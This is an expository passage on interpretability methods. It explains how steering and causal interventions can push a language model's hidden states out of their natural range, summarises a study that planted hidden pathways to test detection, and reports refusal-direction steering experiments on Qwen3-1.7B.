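Steering shows what happens when the hidden state changes, but the new state may be one that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push hidden states outside their natural range. Even combining two natural states can do this. Suppose all the states for one kind of input lie within a distance of 1 of (0, 0), including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the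 second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range because it is 1.41 from (0, 0).

Some of these departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use, and the intervention can then produce the expected behaviour through those parts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering can change a part of the hidden state that is identical for every real input, whereas swapping that part between two inputs would have no effect. A successful swap, like those in the work on stated confidence, is therefore better evidence about what a model normally uses than successful steering.

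Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such unnatural routes. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions on simple grammar and pronoun tasks. They could switch the pathways off to identify the interventions that succeeded only because of them. The distance between the altered state and natural ones detected these interventions poorly, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task for two standard distance measures. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

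This matters for the steering of Gemma, where the added vector's length was at most 6% of a hidden state's typical length. A small vector is less likely to do damage, but its size alone doesn't show that it acted through the model's usual computation.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on the grammar task depended on activity outside the natural range. That method excludes the most likely directions and searches for whatever change produces the wanted answer. The abstention study takes a difference between averages, which involves no such search, so the risk there is probably lower.

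Interventions, like probes, need a baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adding any of three directions to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so success with one doesn't show that it is the one the model uses. Only about a third of the answers continued as real refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, gave the same proportion. Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left right answers intact. The paper concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.
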